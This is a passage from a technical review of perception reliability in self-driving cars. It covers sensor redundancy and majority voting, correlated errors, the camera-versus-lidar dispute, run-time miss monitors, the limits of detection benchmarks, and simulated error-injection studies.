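| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.001 |

The per-frame miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.09%, a difference that few tests would detect, but the probability of missing an object in all ten frames becomes ten million times higher. More frames don't help after about the fifth, because nearly all the remaining misses involve unrecognisable objects. To lower the probability further, the developer has to reduce the number of unrecognisable objects by training the detector on them or adding a sensor that responds to them.

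Many real errors persist across several frames but are not permanent. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a shadow or a partly hidden pedestrian can cause misses until the car has moved. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) makes what it calls an ad hoc assumption that frames are strongly correlated if the car has driven less than a metre between them, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. If this is roughly right, ten frames from a car travelling at 30 metres a second span about 30 metres and are worth about three independent looks. The chance of missing an object in all three is then about 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, even if no objects are permanently unrecognisable. At a city speed of 10 metres a second, the same ten frames are worth little more than one look.

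### Combining three sensors by vote

A car with two sensors can brake when either one reports a danger, or only when both do. Suppose each sensor misses a danger with probability *p* and reports a false one with probability *q*, independently. Braking on either report reduces the miss rate to *p*² but raises the false alarm rate to about 2*q*. Requiring both reports reduces the false alarm rate to *q*² but raises the miss rate to about 2*p*. A majority vote among three sensors can reduce both kinds of error.

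Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose such a vote among three subsystems, each built separately on a different technology. Every subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. They do not assume full independence. Instead, they assume that for any two subsystems

P(both make the error) ≤ *c* × P(one makes it) × P(the other makes it)

The number *c* limits how many times more often two errors coincide than they would by chance. It is 1 for independent errors.

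The majority misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most *p*, the probability that both subsystems in a given pair miss is at most *cp*². Adding this bound over the three possible pairs shows that the majority misses with probability at most 3*cp*². The same argument gives 3*cp*² for false alarms, so the probability of either kind of dangerous error is at most 6*cp*².

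For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *p* must be no more than the square root of 10⁻⁹/(6*c*):

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error probability per hour (*p*) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hours per error, each subsystem | 77,000 | 770,000 |
| Error-free test hours, by the 3/T rule | 230,000 | 2.3 million |
| Chance that a second subsystem fails when one has failed (*cp*) | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 7,700 |

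Because the error probability is squared in the paper's bound, testers only have to show that each subsystem meets roughly the square root of the target. This reduces the necessary data from about 10⁹ hours to about 10⁵. Testers can use recorded data and repeat the test after every major update.

The bound uses probabilities per hour, so it counts two errors as coinciding if they occur in the same hour. This overstates how often independent errors overlap, since two that last a second each would rarely do so. A shared cause removes this safety margin because it produces both errors at the same moment.

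Even a value of 100 for *c* allows few failures from shared causes. In the last row of the table, when one subsystem has failed, the chance that another fails too can be no more than one in 7,700.

The 10⁵ hours of testing establish *p*, but *c* remains an assumption. For the bound to hold, any two subsystems must fail together at most once in 6 × 10⁹ hours, whatever the value of *c*. By the 3/T rule, confirming that directly would take 1.8 × 10¹⁰ hours, several times more than testing the complete car. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly calculate, by a different method, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace.

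### Fog, glare and shared training data

The case for a small *c* is that different sensors have different weaknesses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but may respond to irrelevant metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. They also argue that fog, heavy rain and snow cause different errors in cameras and lidar. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may detect one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. Since the vote counts misses and false alarms separately, these errors don't add up to a majority. They further argue that the lidar's false detections would make the car drive slowly in fog, so even a needless emergency stop would not be dangerous.

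This argument is weaker for lidar than for radar, because fog also dims lidar reflections from distant objects and can make a lidar miss them. Even sensors that fail independently within each kind of weather can have a large *c* overall. If there is fog in 1% of driving hours and it makes each of two subsystems 100 times as likely to miss a danger, *c* is about 26. If fog makes them 1,000 times as likely to miss it, *c* is about 83. It approaches 100 when almost all misses happen in fog.

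In general, the upper limit on *c* is one divided by the fraction of time the condition is present. A condition present for one hour in 10,000 could therefore raise *c* to as much as 10,000, and each subsystem would need a test 100 times as long as if the subsystems' errors were independent. Rare conditions are also the most likely to be missing from the test data.

Glare from a low sun can blind several cameras facing the same way, but it does not affect radar. Three camera-based subsystems could all fail at once, whereas a system with a camera, a radar and a lidar would still have a majority of its sensors working.

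Shared training data can link subsystems that have no weather problem in common. If nobody labelled overturned trucks in the training images, two networks trained on them may both fail to recognise one. Gottschalk and colleagues tested how strongly the errors of separate networks coincide. They measured the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. For two networks that each fail with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is about

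ρ*p* + *p*²

If ρ is much larger than *p*, the second term hardly matters, and adding the second network reduces the error rate only by a factor of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 100, however accurate each network is. In the three-way vote, the same correlation at *p* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a *c* of about 775, which would raise the bound to almost 800 times the target.

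The measured correlations were far higher. Pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when they shared training data and 0.58 when they did not. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference. A mild penalty during training for failing on the same images improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, but a strong one cut average accuracy from 91% to 72% and still left a correlation of nearly 0.3.

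Different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, to simulate different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25.

The experiments used small networks on toy images, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do. Many of the shared errors probably come from ambiguous images, such as a handwritten letter that nobody could read. The experiments still show that separate development is not enough to make errors independent.

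Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, directly testing a perception system would require 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost about €1.2 trillion. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, or roughly €40 million at the same price per frame. A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems would raise the number to 37 billion frames, or about €29 billion.

Some faults occur outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the position of everything a sensor detects. With a calibration fault, every sensor still appears to work, but their measurements no longer match.

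Production cars already use votes of this kind. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 plans its normal path with all sensors combined. It also computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel, and switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. The paper cautions that ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, requires developers to build every channel to the original level of rigour, even when another channel backs it up.

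### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2019 that lidar was expensive and unnecessary. In August 2025 he wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked which sensor should take priority if lidar or radar readings conflict with the cameras'.

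Waymo's executives reject this view. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) sums up their chief's reply as "good luck without it". Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that the company also calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". A robotaxi needs another way to catch missed detections because it lacks the human driver who supervises a driver-assistance system.

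Mobileye's position lies between the two. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues praise cameras for their high resolution, rich texture and low price, and they agree with Tesla that the cost of sensors matters for producing millions of cars. They also say that cameras estimate distance poorly and are sensitive to low sun and bad weather.

Mobileye builds one subsystem that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary sensor fusion, in which all the sensors feed a single model of the surroundings. The company says that testing the two subsystems separately takes tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works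 for software faults, but an outside condition could still affect both subsystems at once, just as both phones would lose their signal in the same tunnel.

Mobileye states on its website that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. That is true only if *c* is 1 and the car reacts when either subsystem reports an object. A car that does this also reacts to the false alarms of both subsystems.

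Musk's question about which sensor should take priority therefore matters, because any rule for settling disagreements trades misses against false alarms. But the car does not have to favor the same sensor every time. In the earlier example, a detection by one sensor adds 2.89 to the log-odds and a miss by another subtracts 2.25. These almost cancel, so the car could slow down gently and wait for the next frame. This works only if the developer knows each sensor's error rates in the current conditions. If the software gives radar too much weight near metal bridges, adding radar could make the car brake unnecessarily.

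Removing a sensor ends the disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the error that caused it. Low sun, fog and darkness can affect every camera at once, and a US safety investigation into Tesla's software concerns poor visibility. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) reports that Musk said pets that are hard to see limit the service at night. Lambert argues that lidar and radar, which emit their own signals, would deal with the problem. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021.

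Different algorithms can provide some redundancy with cameras alone. Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating their position from several cameras. Triangulation could detect a vehicle that looks unfamiliar, but it would not help in thick fog.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the hardware they chose. The argument depends on how often cameras fail at the same moment as lidar or radar, and none of these statements includes a measured rate.

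### Monitors that look for misses while driving

A run-time monitor is a program that checks the perception system during a drive and warns the planner when something seems wrong. Some monitors compare the outputs of different sensors, and others look for signs of trouble inside the detector.

In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) built PerSyS, a monitor that checks whether the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that combines them agree on the objects they report. It also compares each output with those from a moment earlier, since objects cannot jump or vanish. The monitor can identify more faulty components as the developer adds more checks. It can pinpoint one faulty component out of four using outputs from one moment, and two faulty outputs out of eight using outputs from two moments.

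The researchers tested PerSyS in a simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. They recreated a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs where it blocked the lane, which led to 14 collisions.

| Conditions | Critical alarms before an imminent collision | Critical alarms without one | Average time from alarm to impact |
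|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100% | 0% | 4.2 s |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.7 s |
| Rain | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.1 s |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers 45 metres in four seconds and needs only about 21 metres to stop with moderate braking. However, the two columns of percentages add up to 100% in every row, so they appear to show the share of critical alarms that were justified, not the share of dangerous misses that the monitor caught. Each condition also had only ten runs, and the truck blocked the lane in only five of them.

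PerSyS can raise an alarm only if the outputs disagree. It worked here because other sensors detected the truck that the camera missed. If fog or an unusual shape had made every sensor miss the truck, their outputs would have agreed and PerSyS would have raised no alarm. A car with only cameras can still compare frames over time, but it has fewer independent outputs to check against each other.

A monitor can check a detector for errors without a second sensor by using the values that the detector's neural network computes between the image and the final list of objects. These values may follow a different pattern when the network is about to miss something. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to read these values from four layers of a camera-based detector and predict whether the detector had missed at least one object in the frame.

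AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen frame with a miss a higher risk score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. LFA scored between 0.72 and 0.91 on two driving datasets, with two detectors tested on each. At the chosen alarm thresholds, it overlooked between 3% and 21% of the frames with a miss.

Keser and Knoll do not give a false-alarm rate, but their other figures allow a partial estimate. In the test where LFA overlooked only 3% of the frames with a miss, its recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) imply a precision of about 69%, so nearly a third of its alarms were false. That test also had the lowest AUROC, so LFA probably reached high recall by flagging most frames.

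Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) report false alarms in full in *TRIM*. Their monitor reads the intermediate values of a lidar-based detector over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes and counted only objects in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one object there in 15% of the frames.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704, a small gain. The alarm threshold can be set for different levels of recall:

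| Frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Frames without a miss that trigger an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

The last column follows from the other two and the number of frames of each kind. An alarm at the 95% setting raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. A car that braked at every alarm would brake in most frames, including three quarters of those in which the detector had missed nothing. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe TRIM as a lightweight supplementary signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. The detector's own confidence was even less useful, with an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, perhaps because frames with more objects contain both more misses and more confident detections.

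The car needs a safe response to an alarm from any monitor. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several AI models perceive the surroundings and vote, and the system excludes any model that a monitor finds inconsistent. A separate fallback path uses conventional software with no learned model, so gaps in the training data cannot affect it. But fog or a dirty lens could still disable both paths if they use the same sensors.

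## What tests on recorded data show and leave out

The calculations so far start from rates of misses and false alarms. Developers measure them by running a perception system on recordings of real drives and comparing its output with labelled boxes around the objects. Research groups also compete for the highest score on several public benchmarks made from such recordings.

### The main benchmarks and their current scores

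For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, looking for interesting moments such as busy intersections, roadworks, jaywalkers and ambulances. Annotators labelled two frames a second. Argoverse 2 has 1,000 scenes of 15 seconds with ten labelled frames a second, according to *Bridging Perspectives* (2025). The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of about 200 frames each. Waymo matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by their overlap in three dimensions, with a minimum intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026).

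The best detector on nuScenes in 2019 had an mAP of 52.8%. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.7% for a single model that uses cameras and lidar, and lists 77.9% for an older system that merges the outputs of several models. On the Waymo data, *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.1% for a single model from Waymo, up from 81.8% for the previous best of its kind. Detectors that use only cameras score much lower. *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports 39.6% on Argoverse 2 within 50 metres, using maps built on earlier drives.

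| Benchmark | Total length | Object classes scored | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | 10 | 74.7% (cameras and lidar) |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.2 hours | 26 | 39.6% (cameras only) |
| Waymo Open | 6.4 hours | 3 | 83.1% (cameras and lidar) |

The scores are not comparable across rows, because the classes and matching rules differ.

nuScenes also ranks detectors by a combined score, NDS. Half of it is the mAP, and the other half comes from the average errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Narayanan and colleagues report an NDS of 77.2, ahead of 76.7 for the strongest earlier single model. But the official formula gives only about 76.3 for the errors they list, which would put their model behind.

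### Errors that count the same

Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. Suppose the nearer car is stationary, and a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second detects it only at that distance. If the vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it has 7 metres left and must brake at 7.1 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. If the farther car were in the same lane and detected at 50 metres, braking at 1.1 metres per second squared would be enough.

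Averaging over classes also hides important differences. In the 2019 tests, PointPillars and a camera-based detector called MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. PointPillars was far better at detecting cars (68.4% against 47.8%) and pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%) but almost completely failed on bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Both detectors are now obsolete, but nuScenes still weights traffic cones and pedestrians equally in the average.

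Because mAP scores each frame separately, it does not measure how long a miss lasts. Caesar and colleagues therefore also measured the longest time a tracker loses an object. The tracker that used MonoDIS had the shortest such gaps, even though its overall tracking score was only 4.5%, compared with 17.9% for the best lidar-based tracker.

Benchmark scores leave out some objects. The nuScenes labels cover only objects that the car's own sensors could detect, according to *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026), so a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van is absent. The Waymo benchmark counts objects only if they reflect at least one lidar pulse, and the usual range limit is 75 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres a second needs all of that distance to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A car also needs to know an object's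 distance along the line of sight to decide when to brake, but the Waymo scores that researchers usually report for camera-only detectors allow some error in that distance, according to *CAM3DNet* (2026).

Objects with few lidar points are much harder to detect. In *AevaScenes* (2026), four neural detectors that combined five frames had an average precision of 0.82 to 0.90 for moving vehicles with at least 500 points. For vehicles with one to five points, the detectors' average precision was below 0.04, although both groups were within 100 metres. The scoring exaggerates this contrast because it counts every unmatched detection as a false alarm in both groups.

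Accuracy tests also set no time limit for the detector, whereas a car that processes ten frames a second has to drop any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes and found more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of lidar frames, so the recordings rarely test the software in crowded scenes. When they altered the lidar data to make detectors report more objects, average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the percentage of dropped frames by 9%.

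### Scoring errors by the effort of avoiding them

Kaul and colleagues replace equal weights with three physical quantities, which they calculate from the recorded positions and speeds. For a false alarm, they first work out how hard the car would have to brake in each frame to avoid the phantom:

braking = (closing speed)² ÷ [2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)]

The *false speed reduction* (FSR) is the average braking multiplied by the duration of the false alarm. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds while the car drove at about 8 metres per second. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the FSR reached 7.2 metres per second, which was almost the car's speed.

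FSR is useful for ranking false alarms by how strong and persistent they are, but its values are not literal predictions of lost speed. The formula calculates the braking in each frame as if the car had not already slowed down for the phantom, which is how the highest value in the study could reach 200 metres a second, or 720 kilometres an hour.

For a miss, the *maximum deceleration rate* (MDR) is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the object was missing, capped at 10 metres per second squared. If the missed vehicle moves at constant speed, the braking formula is the same as for a phantom. The full formula also covers a vehicle that is speeding up or slowing down.

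The third metric, *lateral evasion acceleration* (LEA), measures how sharply the car would have to steer:

sideways acceleration = 2 × sideways distance needed ÷ (time available)²

The time available is the predicted time to a collision minus the reaction time. The centres of two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, have to be 2.3 metres apart to leave a safety margin of half a metre.

In one scene, the BEVFusion detector missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 labelled frames, or 19 seconds. The MDR reached its limit of 10, which suggests an emergency, but the LEA was only about 0.5 metres per second squared, enough to move a car 1.6 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds. Kaul and colleagues conclude that a gentle lane change would have been enough. However, the calculation does not account for whether the next lane is free, and a car can steer around a vehicle only after detecting it.

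Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if its MDR is at least 4 metres per second squared, and a false alarm critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 metres per second. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below these thresholds. Depending on the detector, dataset and type of vehicle, 19% to 32% of missed vehicles were critical, compared with 0.3% to 13% of false alarms.

These percentages depend heavily on a preliminary check of whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds. The standard check considers every position that either could reach with ordinary acceleration, braking and steering. A narrower check follows only one predicted path for each. The results for all three detectors on nuScenes show how much this matters:

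| | All errors | Critical, standard check | Critical, narrow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 12,656 | 2,946 (23%) | 47 (0.4%) |
| Phantom vehicles | 118,050 | 12,562 (11%) | 99 (0.08%) |

The standard check counts many vehicles as critical that pose no danger. About 90% of the missed cars it counted as critical were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The narrow check may leave out real dangers, such as a vehicle about to turn. The true share of critical errors probably lies between the results of the two checks, but the recordings alone are not enough to determine it.

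The metrics can also change which detector looks better. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its total FSR was a third lower because its phantoms required less braking on average. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's total FSR was more than twice AB3DMOT's. Kaul and colleagues tested every detector at a single confidence threshold, so part of the difference may come from that choice.

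The researchers acknowledge that the metrics do not replace *closed-loop tests*, in which the vehicle acts on what it perceives. In a recording, the car follows the path that its original driver chose. The data therefore cannot show whether the planner would have recovered a second after the vision system missed an object, or whether braking for an object that wasn't there would have caused a collision.

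### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

A developer can also run the planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the plans. Philion and colleagues introduced a metric of this kind, PKL, in 2020. Their planner assigns a probability to each path the car might take. PKL measures how much the probabilities based on detections (*q*) differ from those based on labels (*p*), by adding up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all paths.

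Suppose the planner would brake with a probability of 90%, but a missed car lowers this to 10%. PKL is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the missed car is parked where it does not affect the plan, PKL is zero. But a phantom detection that raises the probability of braking from 10% to 90% also scores 1.76, so the metric does not distinguish a dangerous error from an overcautious one. Kaul and colleagues object that the result has no physical meaning for an individual error. The score also depends on the planner, so missing a cyclist will look harmless if the planner ignores cyclists.

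Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure only increases in danger. Their program predicts many possible futures for both the scene as the car perceives it and a corrected scene. It gives each future a risk value based, for example, on the time to a collision. The metric is the probability that the risk is above a limit in the corrected scene when it is below that limit in the perceived scene.

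The limit adapts to the situation. The developer might set it so that 90% of the futures in the perceived scene stay below it. If only 5% of the futures in the corrected scene stay below it, the probability is at least 1 − 0.05/0.9, or 94%, regardless of how the two scenes are related. In a test on 100 simulated scenarios with injected errors, the method had twice the F1 score of the best alternative and, on average, gave its first warning 4.7 seconds before a collision. However, the researchers created the corrected scene by adding small random errors to the true positions. Labels can provide such a scene for recorded data, but a car on the road would have to construct it from its other sensors.

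A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores the planned path itself. It has been the standard test of planning on recorded data since 2025, according to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NAVSIM combines several aspects of driving into one number, so one can't tell from a low score whether the perception system or the planner was at fault. Other road users in the test also don't react to the car.

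### Too few hours and imperfect labels

The nuScenes validation set is 50 minutes long. By the 3/T rule, a detector with no severe misses in that time could still average up to 3.6 an hour. To match the human baseline on German motorways, it could average only one every 26,000 hours. Showing this would take 78,000 hours without a severe miss, about 14,000 times the length of the whole dataset.

Caesar and colleagues looked for difficult moments when choosing scenes for nuScenes, so an error rate measured on it does not describe an average hour of driving. Even so, rare objects remain rare in the data, and the most common class has 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes a newer group of datasets, starting in 2024, that focus on unusual situations.

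Companies have far more data. Li and colleagues trained Waymo's model on recordings from 169,000 hours of driving in more than ten US cities. A separate test set of that size would be long enough to compare with the human baseline, but labelling it by hand would take a huge amount of work. In Waymo's training data, people labelled about 600,000 ten-second segments out of more than 50 million, and a program labelled the rest. The program can use later frames as well as earlier ones, so it should be more accurate than a detector in a moving car. But if both the program and the detector fail to recognise an unfamiliar object, a test based on the program's labels will record no error.

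Human labels also contain mistakes, which limit how small an error rate a test can measure. Suppose 0.5% of the labels mark objects that don't exist. A perfect detector would then appear to miss 0.5% of objects, or about 600 of the roughly 122,000 in the nuScenes validation scenes. A detector that actually misses 0.1% would appear to miss about 0.6%, and reducing its real misses tenfold would lower the measured rate only to about 0.51%. The PointPillars test described earlier found only three severe miss events, so even one bad label could have changed its result considerably.

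Testers could remove most of these false misses by manually reviewing every disagreement between the detector and the labels, but they would still overlook any object that both the annotators and the detector missed.

Errors in position data can also matter. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that Argoverse 2 recordings are misaligned with one another by up to a few metres. This can cause errors in a detector that relies on maps from earlier drives, but it does not affect one that uses a single recording at a time.

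Sometimes the test scenes are also in the training data. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026), in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, found that 44 of the 50 test frames in a benchmark for roadside sensors were also in the labelled data the organisers had released. Their detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.85 after ordinary training on the released data. Extra training on the 44 frames raised it to 0.89, and copying in the released labels gave 0.99. Even 0.85 is a poor guide to performance on new scenes, because the ordinary training data already included those 44 frames.

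### Night, bad weather and misaligned sensors

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the conditions it meets on the road. A benchmark average can hide the effect of such a shift. About 12% of the labelled nuScenes frames were recorded at night. If a detector's recall were 90% by day and 70% at night, it would miss objects three times as often at night, but its overall recall would still be about 88%. The nuScenes routes covered sun, cloud and rain, so the dataset offers little evidence about snow or fog.

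Researchers can create a shift in conditions artificially. *UniDA3D* (2026) uses software to produce night, haze and rain versions of the nuScenes data. Because every object stays in the same place, the original labels remain valid, and any drop in the score must come from the altered images. However, the value of the test depends on how realistic the artificial weather is. *SARFusion* (2026) trains detectors on the original data and tests them in degraded conditions without further training, which resembles driving a car in weather its developers did not prepare for.

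Narayanan and colleagues measured the effect of a different shift, in which the cameras move slightly relative to the lidar. They cite earlier work showing that vibration and heat can turn a sensor by 0.5 to 2 degrees over time. At a distance of 50 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object sideways by almost 90 centimetres. They tested one version of their detector that corrects for such shifts and one that does not:

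| Camera shift | NDS without correction | NDS with correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.5° and 5 cm | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| 1° and 10 cm | 67.9 | 71.6 |

The larger shift lowered the score by 5.3 points without the correction and by 3.2 points with it. These figures are only a rough guide, because for both versions the reported NDS without any camera shift is more than five points higher than the official formula can give for the errors listed elsewhere in the paper.

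Results also change from one dataset to another. In tests by Kaul and colleagues, BEVFusion detected 60% of cars and 43% of trucks on nuScenes, but 56% of cars and 30% of trucks on Argoverse 2. The datasets differ in their cities, sensors and labelling, so location alone does not explain the drop. Waymo's own model had been trained on tens of millions of examples from the company's cars. Li and colleagues still gave it a final round of training on the Waymo Open Dataset before testing it, to close the gap between the two sets of data. A car that enters a new city may have no labelled local data for such training.

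### Comparing versions on the same scenes

Recorded data are much better for showing which of two versions of a vision system is more accurate. A developer can test both on the same scenes, at little cost and without risk to anyone.

Testing both versions on the same scenes also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 1,000 objects and the new one misses 950. If they drove through different scenes, the random variation in the difference would be about 44 misses, so an improvement of 50 could easily be luck. If they instead ran on the same scenes and missed 900 of the same objects, the old version would have 100 misses of its own and the new one would have 50. The random variation would fall to about 12, and the improvement would be very unlikely to be luck. In practice the variation is larger, because a detector often misses the same object in many frames.

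Li and colleagues used this method to measure what each input contributes. With lidar alone, a smaller version of Waymo's model scored 74.9 on a measure that combines detection with heading accuracy. Adding cameras raised the score to 75.7, and adding a detailed map raised it to 76.1. The 0.8-point gain from cameras is an average over all the test scenes, so it doesn't show how often cameras detect an object that the lidar misses, especially in fog or heavy rain. A developer would also need that count to settle the dispute about sensors described earlier.

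## What happens when errors are injected into a driving system

Researchers test whether a car recovers after missing an object by running the driving software in a simulator, hiding an object from it and measuring what the car does. In such a closed-loop test, the planner keeps making new plans, and Kaul and colleagues note that this can compensate for an error.

These experiments also bear on the chance that a hazard recognised late leads to an accident, which the probability models had to assume.

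### Models that decide when an object disappears

Simulating cameras and lidar in detail takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers leave the sensors out. They instead use the simulator's own list of objects and their true positions. A *perception error model* alters this list before it reaches the planner, for example by deleting a vehicle or moving it.

The simplest model of misses is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with two states, "detected" and "missed". In each new frame, a detected object becomes missed with probability *p*, and a missed object is detected again with probability *q*. Over a long drive, the system misses the object in a fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) of frames, and the average miss lasts 1/*q* frames.

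Suppose two systems follow the same vehicle for an hour at 10 frames a second:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a detected vehicle disappears in the next frame (*p*) | 10% | 0.56% |
| Chance that a missed vehicle reappears in the next frame (*q*) | 90% | 5% |
| Share of frames with a miss | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a miss | 1.1 frames | 20 frames |
| Miss events per hour | 3,240 | 180 |
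| Misses of a second or longer | one in 310,000 hours | 113 an hour |

A test that counts frames would give the two systems the same score. System A's misses are independent from frame to frame and almost never last long enough to matter, while System B loses the vehicle for an average of two seconds at a time. *Perception error modelling for autonomous driving* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with two systems that both detect an object 50% of the time but pose very different risks.

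### Long gaps and frequent misses

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues used a chain of this kind to test the Apollo driving system. They bypassed its perception software and fed the planner an object list altered by the chain. The tests had the car approach a slower vehicle on a straight road and follow it to a red light. The slower vehicle averaged 7, 10 or 15 metres a second, and the chain hid it from the planner for periods that averaged up to 10 seconds. Because the misses were random, the researchers ran each combination of test and error model at least 30 times.

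The car avoided more collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but increases beyond that made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. Even at a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough.

The two quantities are hard to separate in these results, because a system that misses a vehicle more often usually has a longer maximum gap too. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* allows a cleaner comparison. In its 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to find an opening between five vehicles on a one-way street. Those vehicles had the right of way and reached 54 kilometres an hour. About half the runs had no injected errors, and roughly 1% of those ended in a collision.

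The other runs tested either intermittent or permanent errors. For intermittent errors, the program made a random draw in every 14.5-millisecond cycle to determine whether to apply the error. For permanent errors, it made one draw at the start, and any error then lasted for the whole run. Both kinds used the same five probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so errors were active about 18% of the time on average in each group. Permanent errors nevertheless raised the odds of a collision to 3.86 times the level without injected errors, compared with 2.34 times for intermittent ones.

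The type of error mattered too:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injected errors |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Vehicles shifted by an angle | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Wrong distance to the intersection | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The effects behind these averages varied widely. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Shifting every vehicle 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same shift to the left did not significantly change them. The traffic came from the left, so the ranking might differ at another junction.

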